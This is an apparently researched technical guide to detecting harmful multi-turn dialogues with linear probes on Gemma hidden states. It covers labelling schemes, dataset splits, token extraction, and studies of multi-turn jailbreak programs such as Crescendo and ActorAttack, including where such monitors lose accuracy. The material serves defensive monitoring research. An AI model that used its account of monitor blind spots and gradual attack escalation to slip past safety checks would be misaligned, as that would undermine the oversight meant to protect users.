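# Using Hidden States from Gemma Models to Detect Harm in Multi-Turn Dialogues

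## What hidden states are and how a classifier reads them

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) called hidden states. These hold information about the text that the model uses to predict what comes next. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states without changing the language model. Researchers have used probes to screen for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), detect deception and pick out high-stakes conversations. A probe can also classify a dialogue between a user and an assistant as harmful or harmless. Gemma, a family of language models from Google DeepMind, suits this work because anyone can download the models and record their hidden states.

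### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Gemma first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 both have vocabularies of about 262,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its output to the vectors it received.

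This running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, and practitioners usually take it from the residual stream just after the layer has added its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which presents a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 (networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features), describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any one layer typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream.

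Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,560 numbers for every token, so a dialogue of 1,000 tokens yields 34,000 hidden states, or about 87 million numbers. Layer numbers are easy to confuse. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from 0, but the Transformers software library returns a list of hidden states with the embeddings at entry 0, so entry 20 is the output of what Lieberum and colleagues call layer 19.

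Attention in Gemma is causal, meaning that a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. As *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) states formally, the hidden state at position t depends only on the tokens x₁, …, xₜ. In a dialogue, the hidden state at the last token of the fifth turn (a turn is one message by the user or the assistant) can therefore carry information from all five turns. Hidden states from the first turn do not change when later turns arrive, so if the fifth turn changes the meaning of the first, only hidden states from the fifth turn onward can reflect it.

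A hidden state can carry information from earlier turns, but it does not necessarily do so. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes a design in which five "local" layers, which attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, come before each "global" layer, which attends to the whole context. Information from a distant turn can travel through the local layers in hops, since each token attends to neighbours that have already attended further back. Five hops cover roughly 5,000 tokens. In a dialogue longer than that, the final token's hidden states in the first five layers contain nothing of the opening turn, and the sixth layer is the first that can attend to it directly. Even then, Gemma is trained to predict the next token, and a detail from twenty turns ago may do little to help with that, so practitioners have to measure whether the detail survives in the final vector.

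### The linear probe

The simplest classifier on a hidden state is a linear probe, also known as logistic regression:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until labelled harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0, as far as the data allow.

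Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and bias b = −0.2. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. Adding b gives 0.5, and sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62. If the first number in h rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the sum becomes 1.3 and the score rises to about 0.79. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as h moves along it. A linear probe works only to the extent that harmful and harmless examples are separated along one such direction.

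On Gemma 3 4B, the probe has 2,560 weights and one constant, while the model has about four billion parameters. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) fitted probes of the same form to Gemma 4 E4B, whose vectors also hold 2,560 numbers. It averaged the hidden states of the last ten generated tokens and tried layers 20, 28, 34 and 40. The probes were meant to detect when an AI agent loops, drifts or gets stuck during a reasoning task, so the experiment shows how to attach a probe to Gemma but does not test how well a probe detects harm.

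### Gemma as the assistant and Gemma as a reader

A practitioner can put Gemma to work in two different ways, and the costs differ a good deal.

If Gemma is the assistant in the dialogue, it already computes its hidden states to answer, so the probe adds only one dot product. Khan and Khan measured no inference overhead from their probe, whereas periodically asking the same model to assess its own progress in words added about 11%.

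Alternatively, Gemma may serve as a frozen reader of dialogues that users held with some other model. Gemma then needs its own forward pass over every token of the dialogue. It also needs memory to hold its weights, which take up 9.0 GB for Gemma 4 E4B and 64 GB for the 31B model at 16-bit precision, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Gemma writes no reply, so it avoids slow token-by-token generation. If the probe reads layer 20, the practitioner can skip the layers above it. In a live dialogue, Gemma can also store its intermediate results for earlier turns and process only the new tokens.

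When Gemma is the assistant, its hidden states at the end of the user's turn feed directly into its reply and may contain some information about whether it is about to comply or refuse. If Gemma is only reading another model's dialogue, its hidden states can reflect what that model wrote, but they give no access to that model's computation.

In both arrangements, practitioners normally train the probe on finished transcripts, which Gemma processes in a single pass (prefill), whereas a monitored assistant produces its replies one token at a time (decode). Mallagundla and Patel argue that this mismatch is harmless because a causal model computes a token's hidden state the same way in both modes. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B and 4B with 10,000 synthetic single exchanges covering seven business topics. Their detectors, which were small neural networks over sparse-autoencoder features, were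 trained in prefill and generalised to decode. The result supports training on stored text, but I would not read it as evidence about harm, since the labels were topics.

Hidden states also differ from the output of a text-embedding model such as EmbeddingGemma, a separate Google model. An embedding model returns one vector for a whole passage, so the user doesn't have to choose a token or a layer. It is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors, which search software can then compare. This can make harm harder to detect, because a request for help with a fraud and a bank's warning about the same fraud may get similar vectors. A classifier trained on these embeddings is still a sensible baseline for evaluating a probe.

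### The available Gemma models

Only a model's developer can probe it unless the weights are open, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters for download. Hidden states exist only inside the running computation, and customers of a closed model ordinarily receive just text and perhaps some token probabilities. Downloaded weights also stay fixed, which matters because a probe is fitted to one model's vectors, and an unannounced update to the model could make the probe inaccurate.

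| Model | Layers | Vector width | Longest context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 32K |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 128K |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | about 3,850 | 128K |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | about 5,400 | 128K |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 35 | about 1,500 | 128K |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 2,560 | 128K |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | about 3,800 | 256K |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | about 2,800 | 256K |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 5,376 | 256K |

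The layer counts for Gemma 4 come from Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. For Gemma 3 27B, the layer menu on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features, runs from 0 to 61, which implies 62 layers. The count for Gemma 3 12B is an inference from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes some autoencoders placed 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The layers it lists for the 12B model fit a depth of 48. The same method gives 18 layers for the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters.

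Widths marked "about" are estimates, calculated by dividing the embedding table's parameter count by the 262,000 entries in the vocabulary. This works because the table stores one vector of that width for each entry. For Gemma 4 31B, the estimate is within 0.2% of 5,376, the width that Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* takes from the model's configuration file. Code needs the exact width, which is in that file.

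The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for effective parameters, a count that leaves out large lookup tables. The 26B-A4B model activates only 3.8 billion of its parameters for each token, so it runs much faster than you would expect from its total size. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the 12B model on 3 June 2026.

Older Gemma generations are still relevant because published experiments and tools use them. In the first generation, the 2B model had 18 layers of width 2,048 and the 7B model had 28 layers of width 3,072 (Gemma Team, *Gemma*, 2024). In Gemma 2, the 2B, 9B and 27B models have 26, 42 and 46 layers respectively, and the 2B model has a width of 2,304. Both generations handle only about 8,000 tokens of context, which a long dialogue can exceed. Gemma 4 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whereas VentureBeat describes the earlier terms as a custom licence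 with usage restrictions that Google could change at will.

### Error rates and AUROC

A probe returns a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a dialogue is flagged. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. When the threshold is lowered, the false negative rate falls or stays the same, while the false positive rate rises or stays the same.

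The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means every harmful case scores above every harmless one.

Suppose three harmful dialogues score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful dialogue scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless dialogue, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses one of the three harmful dialogues and flags one of the four harmless ones. At 0.35, it misses none and still flags one harmless dialogue. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so an operator cannot use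 it to predict how many false alarms to expect.

Sample size matters as much as the score itself. The best probe that Khan and Khan trained reached an AUROC of 0.840 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. They had only 35 examples, with approximate labels, drawn from an agent's reasoning steps rather than user dialogues. AUROC is computed from pairs of one degraded and one normal example, and 35 examples allow at most 306 such pairs, while the probe had 2,560 weights to fit. Choosing the best of four layers by the same score probably inflated it further.

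### Harm that no single turn contains

These measures apply to whatever unit is labeled, such as a single message or a whole dialogue. The choice of unit matters because some harm is visible only across several turns. Suppose a user mentions that a former partner has moved away and cut off contact. Some turns later, the user asks which gyms near a particular street open before six, and later still asks for help wording a call to confirm another person's booking. Many people ask about gym hours or talk about a painful breakup, and only the combination of messages suggests that the user is tracking someone who does not want to be found.

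Even a good classifier cannot detect that combination if it receives each turn in isolation. Training data can also lack such combinations. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built a guard model (a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe) from a dataset of human conversations, keeping only the first prompt from each.

Because Gemma uses causal attention, a probe can detect the combination only once the last necessary piece has appeared. If the user had asked about gyms first and mentioned the former partner last, the hidden states at the gym question would look like those of any other gym question. No probe could fairly be expected to flag them, even though the dialogue as a whole would still deserve a harmful label.

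## Labelling dialogues and dividing them into training and test sets

A dialogue can be harmful as a whole even if its opening turns are harmless, so anyone building a training set has to decide what each label applies to. A label can apply to a single turn, to a prefix (the dialogue cut off after a given turn) or to the whole dialogue, or it can record the turn at which harm begins. A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, so the choice among these four schemes affects what it detects.

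### One dialogue under four schemes

In an invented five-turn dialogue, a user says that his grandmother lives alone and wants help with online banking, and the assistant explains how to set up an account. In the third turn, the user asks for a phone script that will convince the bank it is talking to her, so that he can move her savings into his own account. The assistant writes the script and advises him on how to sound like her. The user then asks for a shorter version.

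| Scheme | Labels (1 = harmful) | What the classifier learns to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, read alone | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Whether a message is harmful on its face |
| Prefix | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Whether the dialogue so far contains harm |
| Whole dialogue | 1 | Whether a finished dialogue contains harm |
| Start of harm | Turn 3 | When harm begins |

Turn labels are easy to check, but a turn that looks harmless on its own may follow a harmful one. At turn 5, Gemma's hidden states can still carry information about the fraud in turns 3 and 4, and a harmless label trains the probe to ignore it. Annotators can avoid this by reading each turn in context, where they would label the request for a shorter version harmful. Even then, turn labels can differ from prefix labels. If the user had asked for a lasagne recipe in turn 5, that turn would be harmless in context, but the dialogue so far would still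 contain a fraud.

Labelling each prefix of a dialogue suits a live classifier, which sees only the turns so far. Once a prefix is labelled harmful, every longer prefix should also be labelled harmful, or the classifier will learn that later pleasantries cancel out earlier harm. Language models that label data automatically can make this mistake. In an example from *Calling the Bluff* (2026), Qwen3.5 judged a dialogue harmless because it gave weight to the safety advice at the end and overlooked an earlier suggestion to spread an infection to a disliked person. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

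A whole-dialogue label suits someone who reviews finished transcripts. It takes one decision per dialogue and gives no indication of which turn mattered.

Marking the turn where harm starts takes more care, but prefix labels follow directly from that mark, and a developer can use it to measure how many turns late a detector fires. In some dialogues, though, harm has no clear starting point. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set with 4,986 dialogues that drift from a benign topic towards a harmful request over 6 to 34 turns, and notes that the transition is difficult to identify.

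Annotators also need a rule for failed attempts. If the assistant had refused in turn 4, the request would still be fraudulent, but the assistant would have produced nothing harmful. Hu and colleagues point out that datasets differ on how to label such cases. Their own training set counts a dialogue as a jailbreak only if some assistant turn contains harmful content, so failed attacks are labelled safe. Yet they drop the final assistant turn when they run the classifier. If only that reply contains harmful content, the classifier has to predict whether the assistant complied without seeing it. Developers should label attempts if they want to catch harmful users, but if they want to catch harmful replies, they should label successes and include the final reply in the probe's input.

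### Why early turns should not inherit the dialogue's label

Many datasets label only whole dialogues. Copying a harmful dialogue's label to all of its prefixes mislabels those that end before the harm appears. In the banking example, that is two prefixes out of five. The share can be much higher when the harm comes late. Hu and colleagues include 903 dialogues in which a single adversarial turn sits at a random late position in an otherwise benign exchange. If it comes at turn 18 of 20, copying the label mislabels 17 of the 20 prefixes.

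Those prefixes look like the openings of harmless dialogues, so the probe is trained on near-identical inputs with contradictory labels. It minimises the usual training loss by outputting the share of such openings that led to harm in the training data. About 49% of the dialogues in Hu and colleagues' training set are jailbreaks, so an opening that is equally common in both classes will score near 0.49, even if almost nobody who opens a dialogue that way in real traffic goes on to do harm. Worse, the probe may separate the openings by an accidental difference, such as a phrase that the attack-generating program often uses.

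Labelling early turns by what happens later is legitimate if the aim is to forecast harm. Hu and colleagues define a risk score at turn t as Pr(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ), where y is the label of the whole dialogue and x₁, …, xₜ are the turns so far. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that forecasts unsafe continuations from the hidden states of a prefix. The monitor is trained partly on FineHarm, a dataset whose labels reflect where explicit harm starts instead of giving one verdict per response. A forecast can give earlier warning, but the developer has to use training data in which harmful endings are about as common as in real traffic, or correct for the difference. The operator also has to accept that the monitor will flag some people who have so far written nothing harmful.

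Measurements on hidden states fit the idea that early turns contain little harm to detect. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran full attack dialogues and harmless ones through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed each harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones. AUROC was substantially higher at middle and late turns than at early ones. The test is confounded, however, because the direction with the strongest trend came from final turns and should work best on turns that resemble them.

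Annotators can also introduce hindsight. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published 2,177 attack dialogues in which people judged every prompt and response for attack intent. When they found intent, they assigned one or more of 37 categories and a severity from 0 to 10. These raters knew the attacker's objective beforehand. Someone who knows that the banking question leads to a fraud may see intent in turn 1 that nobody could infer from the text. For a live classifier, annotators should label each turn without knowing the attacker's goal or reading later turns.

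### Public multi-turn datasets

Human-written attacks are scarce. The MHJ (multi-turn human jailbreaks) dataset has 537, sorted by tactic. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, used a file that contains only the user's turns. To give Gemma complete dialogues from such a file, a practitioner has to generate the assistant's replies. A record that the original attack succeeded does not show whether it succeeded with the new replies.

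Programs can produce attacks in much larger numbers. Kuo and colleagues labelled dialogues produced by running programs such as ActorAttack and Chain of Attack against GPT-4-series models. *TRACE* (2026) uses 4,000 generated attack dialogues that cover 300 harmful behaviours. In one of its three pairings of attacker and target, Gemma 3 27B was the target and wrote the assistant turns, which makes those dialogues especially relevant to a probe that will monitor Gemma as the assistant.

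*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces HarmAmp, a benchmark of 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios, labelled by the user's goal. Each scenario has a plan of about four steps, and a language model plays the user. On the same malicious test scenarios, the harm score was 86% with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and 14% with GPT-5-mini, so a malicious goal does not reliably indicate that the assistant's replies were harmful.

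Developers should also check that each generated dialogue has more than one turn. Sheta and Masoudi ran the attack program Crescendo on 200 goals, but 51 of the runs failed and left only the original goal, stored as a single prompt. Reading one turn at a time, their detector, which scores gradients from Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.50 on the 149 confirmed successes. Adding the 51 single prompts raised this to 0.59, because an explicit request is easier to detect.

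WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, is the usual source of ordinary dialogues. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that after filtering it holds 529,428 dialogues with 1,242,843 assistant turns. The average dialogue has 2.3 assistant turns, so a classifier could tell WildChat from longer attacks by length. To prevent this, Sheta and Masoudi sampled 2,000 multi-turn WildChat dialogues with the same distribution of lengths as MHJ. They also note that WildChat contains real jailbreak attempts, so labelling all of it harmless would mislabel some dialogues.

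The choice of harmless dialogues can change the result more than the choice of attacks. Sheta and Masoudi's detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 when separating the MHJ attacks from 183 synthetic harmless dialogues, but only 0.76 when separating them from the WildChat sample. The synthetic dialogues were mostly two turns long, polished, and about subjects such as cooking and travel.

Psychological harm depends on the user and may build up over many conversations, so Akpinar and colleagues label single assistant responses for eight observable behaviours instead, including claiming emotions and encouraging the user to replace human relationships. Their training set has 47,062 synthetic responses labelled by language models, and only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels are positive. One human annotator agreed with 92.4% of the labels in a sample of 2,959. That sample was deliberately chosen to have a higher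 proportion of positives than the full set, so the figure does not give the overall accuracy of the labels.

They then applied their detectors to real conversations. DelusionEval contains personal chatbot conversations that show behaviour linked to delusions, and most of it is available only under controlled access. AICompanionBench has 2,123 excerpts from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika. Reddit users chose which excerpts to post, so developers cannot use the dataset to estimate how common a behaviour is in everyday use.

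### Hard negatives and matched goals

A classifier trained on attacks and small talk can succeed by detecting sensitive topics or dialogues that grow more specific. Training on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, makes these shortcuts less useful.

Harmless dialogues can resemble attacks in structure or in topic. Hu and colleagues add harmless dialogues with increasing complexity, polite follow-ups and extended length, all of which also occur in attacks. *TRACE* takes safe prompts that sound sensitive and adds up to three earlier user turns, with replies, that escalate towards each prompt.

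Husieva and Alvarez make the two classes even more similar by matching harmful and harmless goals by topic. A harmless match for the banking fraud would be preparing the grandmother for a call in which her bank asks security questions. Both dialogues involve an elderly relative, a bank and a phone script, but only one involves deception. The same programs generate the dialogues for both classes. If different programs generated them, a classifier could learn to recognise the program instead of the harm.

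Harmful and harmless examples can differ in unintended ways even when the harmless ones are carefully chosen. Guo and colleagues took malicious and benign scenarios from different collections and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 screen them. When a scenario failed the criteria but looked fixable, the model assessed whether a rewrite would make it pass. In the finished benchmark, 242 of the 432 malicious scenarios (56%) are rewrites, compared with 47 of the 446 benign ones (11%). Any phrasing patterns introduced by rewriting are therefore much more common among the malicious scenarios, and a classifier could learn to rely on them.

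### Splitting by goal and by source

Randomly assigning dialogues to training and test sets puts near-copies in both. The 4,000 attacks in *TRACE* cover 300 behaviours, about 13 dialogues per behaviour, so a random split would put almost every behaviour in both sets. *TRACE* also cuts dialogues into prefixes, which makes the problem worse because consecutive prefixes of one dialogue share most of their text.

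Even separate turns of one dialogue tend to be alike. Akpinar and colleagues measured this in 705 DelusionEval dialogues with 6,237 assistant turns. For each behaviour, they divided how often their detector flagged the assistant turn right after a flagged one by how often it flagged assistant turns overall. This ratio, called lift, ranged from about 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for attachment reinforcement, in which the model presents the user's continued company as meeting its own needs. Different behaviours also tended to be flagged in the same response, with lifts from 3.6 to 15.3. The analysis left out encouragement of privacy violations because the detector flagged it too rarely.

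A text-embedding classifier and a language-model judge produced these flags, rather than human annotators. The flags do not establish that one flagged response leads to the next. Suppose that 10% of dialogues contain a behaviour in half of their turns and the rest never do. The overall rate is then 5%, but the rate after a flagged turn is 50%, a lift of 10, even though no turn influences another. Whatever the cause, a test turn is too easy to classify if its neighbours are in the training set.

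The remedy is to assign whole groups, instead of individual examples, to the training, validation or test set. Each group should contain every dialogue that pursues the same goal, all their prefixes, and the harmless dialogues matched to them. Akpinar and colleagues split their synthetic data this way, grouping responses by the test case they came from.

A split by goal tests whether the classifier can handle new aims in a familiar style. A split by source keeps whole datasets or generating programs out of training, so it also tests new styles. Detection rates can differ widely between splits. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a LightGBM classifier, a set of decision trees that reads mainly word frequencies, on single jailbreak prompts. The classifier caught 96% of attacks under a random split that excluded identical texts, and 26% when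 the test attacks came from unseen sources.

A test set from a held-out source needs enough examples of both classes. Majhi and colleagues' source split has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts in its test set. A classifier that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.985 on it (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught). Similarly, if MHJ supplies every attack in the training data and WildChat every harmless dialogue, the classifier can separate the classes just by telling the two datasets apart.

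Hu and colleagues removed a dialogue from their test set if it exactly matched a training dialogue in full, in two or more consecutive turns at the start or end, or in the first or last user message. These rules remove many dialogues built from the same seed, but not paraphrases. Both sets also include harmless dialogues from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OpenAssistant, so although Hu and colleagues call their evaluation out-of-distribution, it does not separate harmless dialogues by source.

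### Running a word-count baseline first

Majhi and colleagues also tested their classifiers on 500 five-turn dialogues that they built from fixed templates. The fifth turn of each repeats a malicious prompt from their test data word for word. LightGBM flagged all 500 dialogues, with a median first flag at turn 2, and only 3.6% were first flagged at turn 5. A support vector machine, here a linear classifier on similar word features, missed 4.0% and first flagged 71.2% at turn 5.

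LightGBM's result doesn't establish that multi-turn harm can be detected early without a language model, because every dialogue came from a malicious prompt. The test therefore gives no false positive rate, and a classifier that flagged every message would also have caught all 500 dialogues. Majhi and colleagues attribute the perfect score partly to the templates. A useful control would put harmless requests into the same templates. If LightGBM also flagged those at turn 2, it would be recognising the template.

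A probe on Gemma's hidden states could rely on the same phrases, because hidden states also encode wording. A high score on generated dialogues is therefore weak evidence that the probe combines information across turns. Before training a probe, a practitioner should fit a logistic regression to word counts, using the same labels and split.

A classifier may need very few words to score well on a random split. On Majhi and colleagues' single prompts, split this way, a logistic regression using just ten words or two-word phrases reached an F1 of 0.784, compared with 0.697 for flagging every prompt. With 100 words and phrases, the F1 was 0.896. With 20,000, it was 0.962 on the random split but only 0.303 on the source split.

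If the word-count baseline performs nearly as well as the probe, the developer cannot use that dataset to show that hidden states add anything. The labels may still be sound, since people who plan a fraud use different words from people who want a recipe. It also helps to run the baseline on the first user turn alone. If the attacks are meant to open innocently, an AUROC well above 0.5 on that turn suggests that the topic or the generator's style reveals the label, and the developer should fix the data before training a probe.

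## Choosing how much of the dialogue Gemma reads and which token to take

Once the dialogues have labels and a clean split, the practitioner runs them through Gemma and saves the vectors for training the probe. A probe that takes one vector per turn uses a tiny share of what Gemma computes, so the practitioner has to decide how much of the dialogue Gemma reads before it computes the vector and which token the vector comes from.

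### Extracting one vector per turn

The practitioner first applies the chat template, which adds fixed markers that show where each turn starts and ends and who is speaking. In the Transformers library, one function call converts a list of messages into tokens with these markers included. Google's chat guide for *Gemma* shows this call with an option that also adds the assistant header, the few tokens that open the assistant's next turn.

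Gemma then processes the whole list in one forward pass without generating any text, and the library returns the hidden states. The code keeps only the layer it needs.

Next, the code has to find the chosen token in each turn. Every turn ends with the same marker, so searching for it finds all the turns. If the marker that closes turn k is at position eₖ, the last token of the message is at eₖ − 1. Google's documentation shows that in Gemma 3 and earlier, a newline follows the marker. If the assistant speaks next, the newline is followed by an opening marker, the word "model" and another newline, so "model" is at eₖ + 3. Gemma 4 has new markers in the same order, as a user's printout shows in *prompt template*, a discussion thread on the model's download page.

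Finally, the code copies the vector at the chosen position and saves it with the dialogue's identifier, the turn number, the speaker and the label. One vector from Gemma 3 4B takes about 10 KB at 32-bit precision. Saving the vectors for every token at every layer of a 2,400-token dialogue would take about 418 MB, even at 16 bits.

Indexing errors are easy to miss because the code still runs. When dialogues of different lengths share a batch, the software pads the shorter ones, so the last position may hold padding instead of text. A user can also type the end-of-turn marker in a message, and the tokeniser may convert it into the real marker, which creates a false turn. The code should check that the number of markers matches the number of turns, and the practitioner should print the chosen tokens for a few dialogues.

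### Why one pass covers every prefix

Gemma's attention is causal, so the hidden state at eₖ depends only on the dialogue through turn k. One pass over the full dialogue therefore gives the same vector for each turn as a separate run that stops after that turn.

Running the whole dialogue through Gemma once takes much less computation than running each prefix separately. With N turns of L tokens each, one pass processes N × L tokens, while separate runs process L × (1 + 2 + … + N) = L × N(N + 1)/2. For eight turns of 300 tokens, that is 2,400 tokens in one pass and 10,800 in separate runs, or 4.5 times as many. For twenty such turns, the figures are 6,000 and 63,000.

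The shortcut fails if the software changes an earlier part of the dialogue when a later turn arrives. Gemma 4 can write out reasoning before it answers, and its standard template drops that reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning from turn 4 is still in the context when the assistant finishes that turn, but the template has removed it by the time the user has sent turn 5. A probe run live at the end of turn 4 therefore receives a different vector from one run on the finished transcript. Cutting off the oldest turns when a dialogue exceeds the context limit has a similar effect, since every later hidden state could have depended on the deleted text.

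A single pass and a turn-by-turn run may produce slightly different hidden states from identical text, because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. These differences are usually too small to matter, but you can check in a few minutes by extracting hidden states from some dialogues both ways and comparing the probe's scores.

### Template rules, the start token and numerical precision

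A probe learns from vectors computed under one exact input format, and changing that format can change every vector. It therefore makes sense to use the same format when training the probe and when running it. Google has a similar rule for fine-tuning the pretrained Gemma models. It allows any markers, as long as the ones used in training are also used later.

The prompt format differs between Gemma generations. Instruction-tuned models up to Gemma 3 accept only user and model roles, so system instructions go inside the first user turn. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new turn markers and a separate system role. Code that searches for Gemma 3's end-of-turn marker will not find the turns in a Gemma 4 dialogue. The system turn also has its own end marker, which the code must not count as the end of the first user turn.

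Because system text comes first, it can influence every later vector. According to Unsloth's *gemma 4* guide, a special token at the start of the system prompt turns on Gemma 4's reasoning mode, so training transcripts and live dialogues should use the same setting. The template can also change after release. In *fix*, the developer lucianommartins proposed changes to the Gemma 4 12B template that affect how it preserves reasoning and whether its opening and closing turn markers match. A practitioner should save a copy of the template with the probe instead of downloading the latest one each time.

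Gemma's input should also begin with a single start token. In a *tokenizer config* for a third-party version of Gemma 4, the chat template inserts this token. If the code applies the template and then tokenises the resulting text with default settings, the tokeniser may add a second start token. Later tokens can then attend to the extra one, and their positions shift by one. Printing the first five tokens is enough to catch this.

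The number format also affects the hidden states. vLLM, a program for serving language models, labels its commands for running Gemma 4 "BF16", short for bfloat16. This 16-bit format covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but is much coarser. Between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so it stores 100.2 as 100. Another 16-bit format, float16, is finer but cannot hold values above about 65,500. The practitioner should convert saved vectors to 32 bits before training the probe. This cannot restore lost digits, but it avoids further rounding when the probe adds up thousands of products. Compressing Gemma's weights to 8 or 4 bits also changes the hidden states, so Gemma should run at the precision used to collect the training vectors.

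### The current turn, the full history or one long message

In the banking dialogue from the previous section, the user's fifth turn asks for a shorter version of a fraudulent phone script. Gemma's hidden states at that turn can reflect the fraud only if Gemma also reads the earlier turns.

A third option is to put the whole dialogue in a single user message. This suits a practitioner who uses Gemma to read another model's dialogues and doesn't want to present that model's replies as Gemma's own. However, the message has only one end-of-turn marker, at the very end, so anyone who wants the vector at that marker for every prefix has to run each prefix separately. In the eight-turn example, that again means processing 10,800 tokens.

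Husieva and Alvarez tested all three options on dialogues with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They added a fourth condition in which the harmful or harmless goal follows several turns of harmless filler. The filler makes the input as long as a real attack without any attack content, so this condition separates the effect of a request's position from the effect of the content before it.

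For training, they used 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones matched by topic. Three attack programs (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) pursued each goal 20 times, with at most ten turns per attempt. From the resulting hidden states, Husieva and Alvarez computed four directions at eight layers spread through each model:

| Direction | Average of | Minus average of | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
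| Single prompt | Harmful goals, asked directly | Harmless goals, asked directly | Last content token |
| Filler control | Harmful goals after filler turns | Harmless goals after filler turns | Last content token |
| Multi-turn | Final turns of attack dialogues | Final turns of harmless dialogues | Last content token |
| Attack outcome | Final turns of successful attacks | Final turns of failed attacks | End-of-turn marker |

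They then scored new dialogues, built from 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals, by how far their hidden states lay along each direction. The full history gave the highest AUROC across models and attack programs. Removing the history or compressing the dialogue into one message generally lowered it. The multi-turn direction did best overall, while the single-prompt and filler directions were less reliable, especially in early layers.

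A direction learned from single prompts could fail on dialogues because earlier turns shift the hidden state of the current message, or because the attack programs write messages that look unlike ordinary harmful prompts. Deleting the history made a difference, which wording alone would not explain, so the earlier turns must contribute to the failure.

It is less clear what the earlier turns contribute. The full history includes the assistant's replies, and by the final turn of a successful attack some of those replies may already be harmful. A probe that detects this harmful text is useful, but it isn't necessarily combining evidence from innocent-looking turns. Also, the harmful and harmless test goals are not matched by topic, unlike the training goals. Many of the harmless ones are questions such as how to roast a turkey or what it costs to enter the Grand Canyon. A longer history gives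 more evidence of the topic as well as of the harm, which could exaggerate the benefit of context. I would still choose the full history as the default, but the size of the gain on hard negatives is unknown.

Husieva and Alvarez report their AUROC values only in charts, so their text gives the order of the conditions but no precise figure for Gemma. They also tested Gemma 2 without the system prompt that told Llama and Qwen to be helpful and safe, because Gemma 2 has no system role.

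### Transfer between attack programs and the link with refusal

Directions usually worked best on dialogues from the program that supplied their training data. Transfer was moderate between Crescendo and ActorAttack and weaker to or from X-Teaming. The directions had low to moderate cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. X-Teaming's direction was the least similar to the others.

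Low similarity and moderate transfer are compatible because harmful and harmless dialogues can differ along many directions, and a direction learned from one attack program may reflect only some of those differences. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that there may be no single universal harmfulness direction for multi-turn attacks. A probe's training data should therefore come from several attack programs.

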